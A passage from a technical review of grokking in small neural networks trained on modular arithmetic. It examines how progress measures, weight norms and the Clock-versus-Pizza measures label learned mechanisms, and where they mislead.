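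Lin and Wang's task was to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. The rule corresponds to a single checkerboard wave, so there are no key frequencies to choose. In the four runs they examined, restricted loss stayed flat for several thousand epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. But the network was changing during that plateau. About 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, brief increases in weight decay already brought generalisation forward, and larger increases brought it forward more. A flat restricted loss is therefore weak evidence that the network isn't changing.

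### From a training curve to a label

Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the mechanism of a finished network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. In a sweep, they have many finished networks and don't yet know which contain the mechanism.

The immediate problem is choosing the key frequencies, which differ between seeds. Nanda and colleagues take a Fourier transform of the weights that map the last hidden layer to the logits and keep the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients", which requires a judgement about what counts as nontrivial. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) uses a simpler rule, taking the five frequencies with the largest norms in the embedding for each of six seeds. This is easy to reproduce, but five is not always the right number. Nanda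 and colleagues' five original seeds had three to five key frequencies, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports six to eight in networks that read their inputs one after another. The rule also returns five frequencies for a network that has only memorised.

The invented runs below show what can go wrong. Each run trains a model on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs, and reaches a training loss near zero. The rule always selects five frequencies, and a run is labeled "circuit" if its restricted loss is below 1 and its excluded loss is above 1.

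| Run | Test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lookup table | 1% | 4.2 | near 0 | no circuit |
| B: Fourier circuit with five frequencies | 100% | near 0 | 6.7 | circuit |
| C: circuit still partly hidden by memorisation | 5% | 0.9 | 1.8 | circuit |
| D: Fourier circuit with all 56 frequencies | 100% | 3.1 | near 0 | no circuit |

The measures classify A and B correctly. They can also be more informative than accuracy, since in C they detect a circuit in a network that still fails the test. But C's label depends on the cut-off, and a stricter limit of 0.5 on the restricted loss would reverse it.

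D gets the same label as the lookup table, even though it has learned the rule. If D gives the correct answer a logit of 20 and every other answer 0, this peak contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Keeping only five of them shrinks the peak to about 1.8, which is too small for a confident answer, while deleting five leaves it almost intact.

Selecting all 56 frequencies would correct the result for D but make the result for A wrong. The restricted logits for a pair would be the average over all pairs with the same sum. About 30% of those are training pairs, for which A's lookup table has stored the correct answer. If A gives stored answers a logit of 20 and everything else 0, the average favours the correct answer by about 6, and the restricted loss falls to about 0.3. A would therefore pass the restricted-loss test even though it is a pure lookup table. Restricted loss can distinguish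 the rule from a table only if the set of key frequencies is small, and it gives the right result only if the circuit really uses a small set.

Nanda and colleagues mention a version that needs no selection, which computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and takes the largest. This would not help with D either, because no single frequency matters much in D.

He and colleagues studied a network like D, with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. They found that each neuron specialised in one frequency and that together the neurons covered all 11. They also prove that an idealised network of this kind produces a peak at the correct answer and smaller false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$.

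A measure can also miss a solution whose waves fit together differently. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) extracts the strongest frequency and the offset of each neuron's waves, then builds an idealised network from them. For four of the five activation functions tested, the idealised networks added almost perfectly. For the fifth, tanh, the trained networks were 99.6% accurate but their idealised versions only 0.8%. The tanh networks had strong periodic structure, but the offsets of many output waves differed by half a turn from what the reconstruction assumed. (Whether such measures can separate two known Fourier algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, is the subject of a later section.)

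Nanda and colleagues varied the share of pairs used for training. Networks given at least 60% of the pairs generalised without delay, while those given 30% to 50% grokked, but all of them converged on the Fourier algorithm. In a phase diagram of this sweep, the border between grokking and immediate generalisation would therefore not mark a change of mechanism.

The network trained on 80% of the data fits the description less well. The cosines of its two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in its logits, compared with 91% to 99% for the other runs with 40% to 90% of the data. It still had over 99.95% test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues reasonably count it as a variant of the same algorithm, but a 90% cutoff for explained variance would put it in a different phase.

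### Measures that assume less

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) does not require a list of key frequencies. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, applied it to this task, borrowing it from the physics of localisation. One takes the weights that connect a neuron to the possible inputs, computes their Fourier transform, and finds the share $q_\nu$ of the total power at each frequency $\nu$. Then

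$$\mathrm{IPR}=\sum_\nu q_\nu^2 .$$

A neuron with its power split equally among $m$ frequencies has an IPR of $1/m$, which is 1 when all the power is at one frequency. The IPR is the reciprocal of the participation ratio that Guo and colleagues used to count features.

A standard Fourier transform splits the power of a real wave equally between $\nu$ and $p-\nu$. If we count these as separate frequencies, a perfectly periodic neuron has an IPR of 1/2 instead of 1. An IPR cut-off from one paper may therefore be meaningless in another that counts frequencies differently.

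Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, used the IPR to examine networks in the different phases of a large sweep. They trained two-layer networks with 500 neurons to add modulo 97, after replacing some training labels with random ones. A network can fit those corrupted labels only by memorising them. The sweep covered 17 values for the share of data used in training and 19 levels of label corruption, at several strengths of weight decay or dropout (switching off random neurons during training).

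Their diagrams contain these phases:

- **Coexistence:** the network generalises and also memorises the corrupted labels.
- **Partial inversion:** it generalises but memorises only some of them. On the others, it gives the true answer.
- **Full inversion:** it generalises and memorises none of them, so test accuracy is higher than training accuracy.
- **Memorisation:** it fits the training labels and fails on the test pairs.
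- **Forgetting and confusion:** it ends with poor accuracy on both. In forgetting, it had generalised earlier, before very strong weight decay shrank its weights towards zero.

Doshi and colleagues assign all these labels by accuracy. For example, coexistence requires at least 90% on both the training and the test pairs. The IPR is separate evidence about the mechanism. In the coexistence phase, the neurons form two groups, one with high IPR and one with low. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting from the lowest IPR, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell and test accuracy remained high. When they started from the highest, test accuracy fell and the network still reproduced the corrupted labels. This is good evidence that the two groups do different jobs, stronger than a correlation between IPR and accuracy would be.

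The IPR also shows that networks with the same label can differ internally. With strong weight decay, networks in full inversion have almost no low-IPR neurons. With batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity by a learned factor, the network still has low-IPR neurons, but they have little effect on its output. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases. An average IPR would, but it would also exaggerate how much memorisation affects the batch-normalised network's output.

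Networks can also have a high IPR without a delay in generalising. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found a mean IPR of 0.43 in networks that grokked and 0.53 in networks that learned steadily, which again suggests that the delay is separate from the learned features.

Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies have the same norm and approaches 1 if a few have nearly all of the total norm. If $k$ of 56 frequencies have equal norms and the rest have none, it equals $1-k/56$, or 0.91 for five key frequencies. Because the Gini coefficient describes a whole weight matrix, it can be 0 even when each neuron has an IPR of 1, as can happen in a network like D.

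A cut-off on the Gini coefficient would misclassify some networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout instead of weight decay. In the networks trained with half the neurons switched off at each step, the embedding's coefficient was only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 in the one-layer networks trained on 40% to 90% of the data. But these networks had over 99.95% test accuracy, and cosines at five to seven key frequencies explained 86% to 89% of the variance in their logits.

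The control parameter can also shift the Gini coefficient. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports the same kind of rise in the coefficient at several weight decays and for the moduli 53, 97 and 113. Shuffling a trained network's weights brought the coefficient down to the level of random weights, so the high value comes from how the weights are arranged. But stronger weight decay typically raised the coefficient, so the paper claims only that the pattern is robust, not the absolute values. With a fixed cut-off, this shift could cause some of the apparent change along a weight-decay axis.

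Measures of how many neurons take part have a different weakness, which is that they can change a lot while the algorithm stays the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared many learning rules on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, according to checks of the frequencies, the logits and the known alternative algorithm. With a standard rule, the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer was about 154 of 256. Equalising the size of the learning signal that each neuron received raised this number to 254, while test accuracy dropped only from 99.8% to 97.6%. A phase diagram based on this count would show two phases with the same algorithm.

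*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) measures cooperation between neurons without Fourier analysis. Its measure, O-information, is positive when variables mostly repeat the same information (redundancy) and negative when they carry information only in combination (synergy). Three copies of one random bit have an O-information of 1. Two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ have an O-information of −1, because no single bit reveals anything about another, but any two determine the third.

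Clauw and colleagues distinguished five stages of training at a weight decay of 0.1, including a rise in synergy, a collapse and a second rise. At a weight decay of 2.0, the collapse and second rise did not occur. To test whether the synergistic neurons caused generalisation, they retrained those neurons alone and compared them with the remaining neurons. In the networks with a single clear rise, the difference between the two groups was not large. High synergy is a sign that something is being reorganised, but it does not identify the circuit.

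Another option is to test a network's features directly. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) fits a new linear output layer to the features, using only the training pairs, and checks whether it predicts the held-out answers. This can reveal useful features that the network's own output layer does not yet use. But any algorithm with suitable features would pass this test. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) acknowledges a similar drawback in its own general-purpose measures, which need no analysis of the task but are harder to relate to the learned algorithm.

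### Structure and accuracy across a sweep

Large sweeps still tend to classify runs by accuracy. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 runs of addition modulo 23, across 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays, and classifies each run as grokking, memorisation, forgetting or no fitting by whether accuracy passes 90%.

Swaroop's sweep shows what such a map can miss. It varies the share of corrupted training labels from 0 to 30%, with 15 seeds at each level. Validation accuracy falls from almost 100% without corruption to 55% at 10%, 5% at 20% and 0.4% at 30%, but the average periodicity of the neurons' weights declines only gradually. At 30% corruption, the idealised networks that Swaroop built from the extracted frequencies and offsets were still 95.8% accurate. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, which is chance.

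Accuracy places the networks at the two ends of this sweep in different phases, but their frequencies and offsets indicate that they contain much the same algorithm. However, the reconstruction replaces every neuron's weights with clean waves of equal strength, which the noisy networks do not have, so it shows that their weights contain the ingredients of the algorithm but not that their outputs depend on it. Computing the excluded loss on the uncorrupted training pairs would help test this dependence, provided that the deleted set covered the many frequencies these networks use.

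## Can the weight norm tell one mechanism from another?

The Fourier measures only help researchers who already know which algorithm to look for. The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of a network's squared weights, needs no such knowledge and takes one line of code. It also has an obvious appeal for grokking, where weight decay shrinks the norm as the network clears away what it memorised. One might therefore hope that a high norm indicates a lookup table and a low norm indicates the rule. (In the toy autoencoder, the squared norm meant something else, a rough count of stored features.)

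### The Omnigrok account

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) measured how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. They trained a network at each of many fixed norms $w$, rescaling the weights to norm $w$ after every step, and recorded both losses at the end. The rescaling meant that training could change only the direction of the weight vector (the list of all the weights, divided by its norm).

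The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm. It is high at small norms, where the network can't fit the data, and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest values in a zone around some norm $w_c$. Networks with norms above that zone fit the training data but fail on the test data.

On this account, grokking happens when a network finds itself far to the right of the zone. It quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so only weight decay still moves the network, and it shrinks the norm exponentially. With weight decay $\gamma$, a starting norm $w_0$, and time in units that absorb the learning rate,

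$$w(t)\approx w_0e^{-\gamma t},\qquad\text{so the norm reaches } w_c \text{ at } t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

Halving the weight decay should double the wait. Transformers trained on modular addition followed this relation across about two orders of magnitude.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also used the account to create and remove grokking. Networks usually learn MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without delay, but a delay appeared when the researchers trained on 1,000 images instead of 60,000 and started from enlarged weights. On modular addition, the delay almost vanished when they held a transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value.

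This is good evidence that the norm affects when a network generalises. But the account is about losses, and two networks with the same norm and loss could still compute their answers differently. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark say the U shape is common in experiments but not provably universal.

### Same function, different norm

A simple example shows that the norm cannot identify a computation. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, multiply $W_1$ by 10 and divide $W_2$ by 10. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the two factors cancel:

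$$\tfrac{1}{10}W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10\,W_1x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x).$$

The new network gives the same output for every input. If both matrices had norm 5, though, the total norm has gone from $\sqrt{25+25}\approx7.1$ to $\sqrt{2500+0.25}\approx50$. (If the first layer has biases, they must be multiplied by 10 as well.)

The same rescaling can give networks that compute different functions the same norm. Suppose one such network contains a lookup table and another contains the rule. We can rescale the layers of whichever has the lower norm until the two norms match, without changing any of its answers. No cut-off on the norm could then separate the two networks.

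In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive constant $c$ multiplies every logit by $c^L$. The highest logit stays the highest, so the network's answers depend only on the direction of its weight vector. Changing the norm alone changes only how confident the network is in those answers.

Trained networks don't use all of this freedom, because weight decay penalises unequal layer norms. If two layers have norms $a$ and $b$, the rescaling with the lowest total norm gives both layers the norm $\sqrt{ab}$. So networks trained in similar ways could have comparable norms, and the norm might still track mechanism among them, but only experiments can show whether it does.

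### The search for a characteristic norm

If generalising networks always had about the same weight norm, the norm might serve as a marker. Manir and Rupa (2026) looked for such a value in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained six different networks on addition modulo 97, with one seed each, and logged the root-mean-square norm (the total norm divided by the square root of the number of weights) every 2,000 steps. The five networks of width 512 generalised at a root-mean-square norm of 0.0219 ± 0.0032, while the sixth, of width 256, generalised at 0.0695.

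The agreement among the five networks is weaker than it looks. Two of them are transformers that differ only in weight decay, yet they generalised at 0.0254 and 0.0160, the highest and lowest of the five values. The transformers also have nearly three times as many weights as the other three networks. The total norms, calculated by multiplying each value by the square root of the network's number of weights, range from about 24 to 46.

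Manir and Rupa also examined the frequencies in three networks trained in the same ways. Two of these networks, which had different activation functions, shared only two of their five strongest frequencies, although their counterparts in the norm experiment generalised at almost the same norm. The two networks may well have learned versions of one algorithm, but the difference in their frequencies does not show up in the norm.

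In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) instead looked for a characteristic ratio of the norm at generalisation to the norm at memorisation. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the ratio was always below 1, with a median of 0.42. Kataria conjectures that networks generalise when this ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. But the middle half of the runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.54, so about a quarter generalised at a ratio above 0.54, before reaching the proposed range.

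Other studies found networks whose weight norm did not indicate how well they generalised. *Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) compared pairs of networks with the same depth that learned MNIST from different amounts of data. Their test accuracies followed clearly different curves, some rising in two separate jumps, but their norm curves largely overlapped and fell smoothly throughout. The rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions in a layer's activity, differed between the networks and changed when accuracy did.

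The norm can even rise during grokking. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a student network to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. The student generalised without weight decay while its norm grew, even with only 20% of the pairs, too few for ordinary training to succeed. This is not the usual route to generalisation, because a teacher's probabilities contain much more information than the correct answers, but it shows that generalisation doesn't require a falling norm. In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha likewise reports grokking outside the expected range of norms and concludes that the norm usually correlates with grokking but does not cause it.

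### Holding the norm in place

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, whereas the studies above only observed it. They first trained two-layer networks on modular addition without controlling the norm, and recorded its value when test accuracy passed 90%, which they call the critical norm. For $p=59$ and a weight decay of 1, the critical norm varied by only 1–2% as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65% (56.4, 55.9, 54.8, 55.1 and 55.7).

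The critical norm depends much more on other settings. It fell from about 63 at a weight decay of 0.3 to 49 at a weight decay of 3, and rose from 42 at $p=29$ to 67 at $p=97$. A norm of 55 is typical of a network that has just generalised at $p=59$, but it is far above the critical norm at $p=29$ and far below the critical norm at $p=97$. Even if a cut-off worked for one modulus, it would not carry over to another.

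Truong and colleagues then intervened on the norm. Starting between memorisation and generalisation, they rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at $\rho$ times its critical value. They used four values of $\rho$ and four learning rates, with 16 seeds for each combination and up to 30,000 steps per run. Runs with the same seed shared initial weights and a data split.

Networks generalised at all four norms, but the time they took rose steeply with the norm. The critical norm is therefore not a gate, which would have stopped networks held above it from ever generalising. The table gives the median times at $p=59$, alongside the times predicted by scaling up the $\rho=1$ time using an exponential with exponent 7.5.

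| $\rho$ | Norm held | Steps, learning rate 0.001 | Exponential prediction | Steps, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 1,324 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,558 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 38,682 | 16,893 |

Between $\rho=0.85$ and $1.15$, the times fit

$$T(\rho)=T_0\,e^{7.5(\rho-1)},$$

where $T_0$ is the time at $\rho=1$. Repeating the sweep for $p=41$, 53, 59 and 71 gave exponents from 7.9 down to 7.1, and a single shared exponent of 7.5 fitted all four moduli well. The smallest modulus, $p=31$, was an exception. At $\rho=0.85$ its networks did not generalise within the budget, perhaps because so small a norm leaves too little room for the solution.

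The constant rescaling does not itself explain the delay, since the same procedure at $\rho=1$ produced essentially no delay. Rescaling once and then letting training continue freely also had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back. In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) started several runs from the same saved state. Networks held at the norm they already had took a median of 7,200 further steps, and networks held at 1.15 times that norm took 24,162. Both groups underwent the same procedure, so the norm at which they were held must have caused the difference.

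However, Truong and colleagues make too strong a claim when they say that no weight decay reaches the slow, high-norm states produced by holding the norm above its critical value. For this comparison they used only weight decays of 1 or higher. Their free runs with a weight decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same norm as at $\rho=1.15$.

The experiment also suggests that the high test loss on the right-hand side of Omnigrok's U may partly reflect how long each run lasted, at least on modular addition. Those curves show the test loss when constrained training stopped, and if networks held at a high norm eventually generalise, their loss would have fallen with longer training.

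### Where the exponential stops working

At $\rho=1.30$, the measured times fall below the exponential by roughly 30% at $p=59$ and 60% at $p=41$. Truong and colleagues describe this as saturation, meaning that the delay grows more slowly at high norms. Every seed generalised in a longer version of this test, so the 30,000-step limit does not explain the shortfall.

Rounding error might explain the saturation. Truong repeated the two highest norms at $p=59$ with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. At $\rho=1.15$, the results agreed. At $\rho=1.25$, the 32-bit networks generalised after about 25,000 steps, but rounding had set the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1 for 31% of the training pairs. The 64-bit networks had not generalised after 60,000 steps, more than twice as long as the exponential predicts. So with more accurate arithmetic, the delay at high norms may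 grow faster than the exponential rather than saturate. The evidence for the exponential is solid only up to about $\rho=1.15$, and there may be a norm above which these networks never generalise.

The norm's effect also depends on architecture. Most transformers use LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before it by 10 leaves the output essentially unchanged. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation varied by about 16% across data fractions, but the norm of the final matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm, varied by only 3–5%. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most about doubled the delay. Without LayerNorm, the delay again grew exponentially with the norm, with an exponent of about 15, twice as steep as before. The median time rose from 718 steps at $\rho=0.85$ to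 6,608 at $\rho=1$ and 73,966 at $\rho=1.15$.

Truong and colleagues also tried sparse parity, where a network must report whether an odd number of certain bits in a longer string are 1, without being told which bits count. The norm at generalisation was again almost independent of the learning rate, but this time it varied with the amount of training data. Holding the norm high merely reproduced the effect of weaker weight decay.

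Even in the networks where the exponential holds, the norm seems to act mostly through the size of the logits. Larger weights produce larger logits, which push the probability of each correct training answer towards 1. The training signal then almost disappears, and the network changes slowly. To separate the two, Truong held the norm fixed and divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the loss. At $p=59$, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 1.15 increased the median time from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Keeping $\rho$ at 1.15 and dividing the logits by 1.7 reduced it to 3,450. Restoring the logits to their original size removed 83% of the added delay at $p=59$ and 89% at $p=97$.

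When the networks trained on squared error, which fixes the size of the correct outputs, the same increase in norm had about half the effect and did not work through the logits. The interpretation of a given norm therefore also depends on the loss function.

### The norm as an outcome and as a control parameter

In an ordinary run, training produces both the final norm and the final mechanism, and weight decay influences both, so they can be correlated without either determining the other. In the clamping experiment, the experimenter sets the norm, which makes it a control parameter. The experiment shows that setting the norm affects how long generalisation takes, but it doesn't support using the norm to label what a network has learned.

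The weight norm is a poor way to tell mechanisms apart. During a clamped run, the norm stays constant while the network goes from failing on unseen pairs to answering them correctly, so no cut-off could separate the two stages. Networks also generalised at norms of 46, 55, 63 and 71, and any cut-off between 46 and 71 would split these networks into different phases even though all of them had generalised.

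*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) shows that networks with matching norms can also differ in whether they generalise. Howe trained transformers without LayerNorm to add modulo 97, with an extra loss term that pulls together the internal representations of training pairs with the same sum. This raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. Howe then repeated 15 of the runs without the extra term, forcing the norm to follow the same course as in the original run, and none of them generalised.

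The exponential predicts this second result. At twice the critical norm, an exponent of 7.5 gives a delay about 1,800 times longer than usual, far beyond the budget. The first group's success at those norms is surprising. Merely adding a loss term can't explain it, because when the term grouped the training pairs at random, the norm also rose far above normal and none of 20 runs generalised.

Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, tested more directly what information the norm carries. Truong took pairs of networks that had started from different seeds and had not yet generalised, combined the norm of one with the weight direction of the other, and continued training. The experiment used ten pairs for modular addition and ten for modular multiplication, each combined both ways. In all 40 cases, the final network's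 frequencies were closer to those that the donor of the direction eventually learned. A random direction at the same angle from the original did not have this effect, so the donor's particular direction mattered. The norm shifted the time to generalisation about 30% of the way towards its donor's time and had no detectable influence on the frequencies.

This experiment compared versions of a Fourier circuit that use different frequencies, not two different algorithms. But if the norm carries no information even about the frequencies, it is a poor candidate for distinguishing algorithms.

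Truong also kept one network's norm fixed and gradually turned its weight direction towards the other's. The final frequencies switched abruptly, early in the turn for networks with a high norm and late for networks with a low one. The high-norm networks were also the furthest from generalising, so the norm may have reflected how far their circuits had developed. The result therefore does not establish that a high norm makes a network easier to redirect.

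### A boundary that moves with the budget

Suppose an experimenter holds networks at various norms, trains each for a fixed number of steps, and colours the map by whether they generalised. If the budget is $k$ times $T_0$, the exponential puts the apparent boundary where $e^{\alpha(\rho-1)}=k$, that is, at

$$\rho^*=1+\frac{\ln k}{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ standing for the exponent. The table gives the boundary for the two architectures. The last two entries for $\alpha=7.5$ lie above $\rho=1.15$, where the exponential is less certain.

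| Budget | Boundary for $\alpha=7.5$ (two-layer network) | Boundary for $\alpha=15.45$ (transformer without LayerNorm) |
|---|---|---|
| $2T_0$ | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| $3T_0$ | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| $5T_0$ | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| $10T_0$ | 1.31 | 1.15 |

A network held at $\rho=1.12$ would therefore get the label "memorisation" with a budget of $2T_0$ and "generalisation" with a budget of $3T_0$.

Truong and colleagues made this mistake themselves in an earlier report, where they concluded from 20,000-step runs that a high norm prevents grokking. At the standard learning rate, no network held at $\rho=1.30$ had generalised by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. The transformer at $\rho=1.15$ also appeared stuck after 30,000 steps, but it generalised at around step 74,000.

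Such a boundary is easy to mistake for a real one. It looks crisp because the time rises so steeply with the norm that a 10% difference in speed between seeds shifts the boundary by only about 0.013. It also seems robust because it moves with the logarithm of the budget. Training for 20% longer would shift it by only 0.024, which is less than the spacing of most grids.

The boundary's position also depends on the training objective. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), networks held at constant norms between 35 and 70 took about 31 times longer to generalise for every 10 units of norm with plain training, but only 1.22 times longer with the extra loss term. The first figure is a lower bound, because plain runs at high norms never finished. At these rates, doubling the time to generalise takes about 2 more units of norm with plain training and 35 with the extra term.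 The same training budget would therefore produce a boundary just above the best norm with plain training, and perhaps no visible boundary with the extra term.

The problem also affects experiments that don't clamp the norm. Kataria mapped grokking across learning rates and weight decays, counting a network as non-grokking if it had not generalised by step 150,000. Nearly all networks generalised at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that a weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. But among the runs that did generalise, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to the weight decay to the power −0.64, so lowering the weight decay from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the time by about 4.4. Any network that needs more than about 34,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 would then miss the 150,000-step cutoff at 0.1, so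 the cutoff alone could produce much of the boundary between grokking and non-grokking networks.

Training for longer can test whether a boundary of this kind is real. If it comes from the exponential with $\alpha=7.5$, training ten times longer should move it by about 0.31 in $\rho$, but the boundary should stay in place if the norm prevents generalisation. Nobody has yet reported a longer run for the 64-bit networks at $\rho=1.25$, which had not generalised after 60,000 steps.

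## What happens when two measures are used to separate two algorithms?

Networks are hardest to sort by mechanism when they all generalise perfectly, because accuracy then can't distinguish them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to sort such networks for modular addition. They varied the attention and width of a small transformer, measured two quantities on each trained network, and reported a boundary between two algorithms, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. Two years later, another group examined the same kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, and concluded that all of them use the same algorithm.

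### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms begin as the Fourier circuit does, by placing each number $a$ on a circle, at $E_a=(\cos w_ka,\ \sin w_ka)$ with $w_k=2\pi k/p$.

The Clock is Zhong and colleagues' name for that circuit. It multiplies coordinates of $E_a$ by coordinates of $E_b$, and each circle contributes

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc}=\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

to the logit of the answer $c$. Zhong and colleagues argue that attention can do the multiplying. Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between input positions, and it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the inputs.

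The Pizza needs no such multiplication. It averages the two vectors, which gives a point inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The direction of this point gives half the angle of the sum, except that the point may lie on the opposite side of the centre. The network then doubles the angle with absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and this also removes the ambiguity about sides. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily. The result is

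$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 5 + 11 all come to 4. The Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in all three cases, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.87 and 0. The last logit is 0 because 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction.

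Zhong and colleagues used $p=59$, where no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle but some come close. Networks handle these pairs by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong for some values of $a-b$.

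### The two measures

The measures come from comparing two one-layer transformers. Model A has constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally, and Model B has ordinary attention.

Gradient symmetricity tests whether a small change to $a$'s vector affects a logit in the same way as a small change to $b$'s vector. It is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients,

$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\mathrm{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right),$$

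over a set $S$ of 100 random triples. The output of a Pizza depends only on $E_a+E_b$, so the two gradients are identical. For the Clock, their similarity works out as $\cos(w_k(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer, $L_{a,b}$. It compares the spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference $d$ to its spread among all pairs:

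$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_d \mathrm{std}\,(L_{i,i+d}\mid i)}{\mathrm{std}\,(L_{i,j}\mid i,j)}.$$

A Pizza's correct logit depends only on the difference, so the numerator is zero.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Pizza | 100% | 0 |
| Model A (constant attention) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Model B (ordinary attention) | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Exact Clock | 0% | undefined |

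Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock because all its correct logits are equal, which makes both spreads in the ratio zero. A high score in a trained network therefore reflects variation in the correct logits that is mostly unrelated to $a-b$ and doesn't come from the Clock formula. The ratio also doesn't depend on the size of the variation, so a network whose correct logits were almost constant would score as a Pizza if their slight variation followed $a-b$.

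If the spread is similar at every difference, a score of $q$ means that $a-b$ accounts for about $1-q^2$ of the variance in the correct logits, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B. Model B is the reference Clock, but it is not a very pure one, because $a-b$ still accounts for some of the variance and its gradient symmetricity is a third of the way from the exact Clock's value to the exact Pizza's.

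Constant attention can produce high gradient symmetricity by itself. A network with constant attention adds its two input vectors with equal weight. Apart from a skip connection that carries $b$'s vector forward separately, its output can depend only on their sum, so the gradients have to match regardless of what the network has learned. Model A's score of 99.37% is therefore weak evidence about its algorithm. In a sweep that varies how constant attention is, the control parameter directly changes gradient symmetricity, as weight decay did with vector lengths in the superposition sweep.

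There is better evidence that Model A is a Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a constant-attention network. This time the Clock formula fit better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. They traced this to a weak second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. It adds most to the correct logit when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weakest. The main computation still follows the Pizza, but the second frequency makes the total output look like a Clock. A label based on fitting logits therefore depends on whether researchers fit one circle or the entire output.

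### Drawing the boundary

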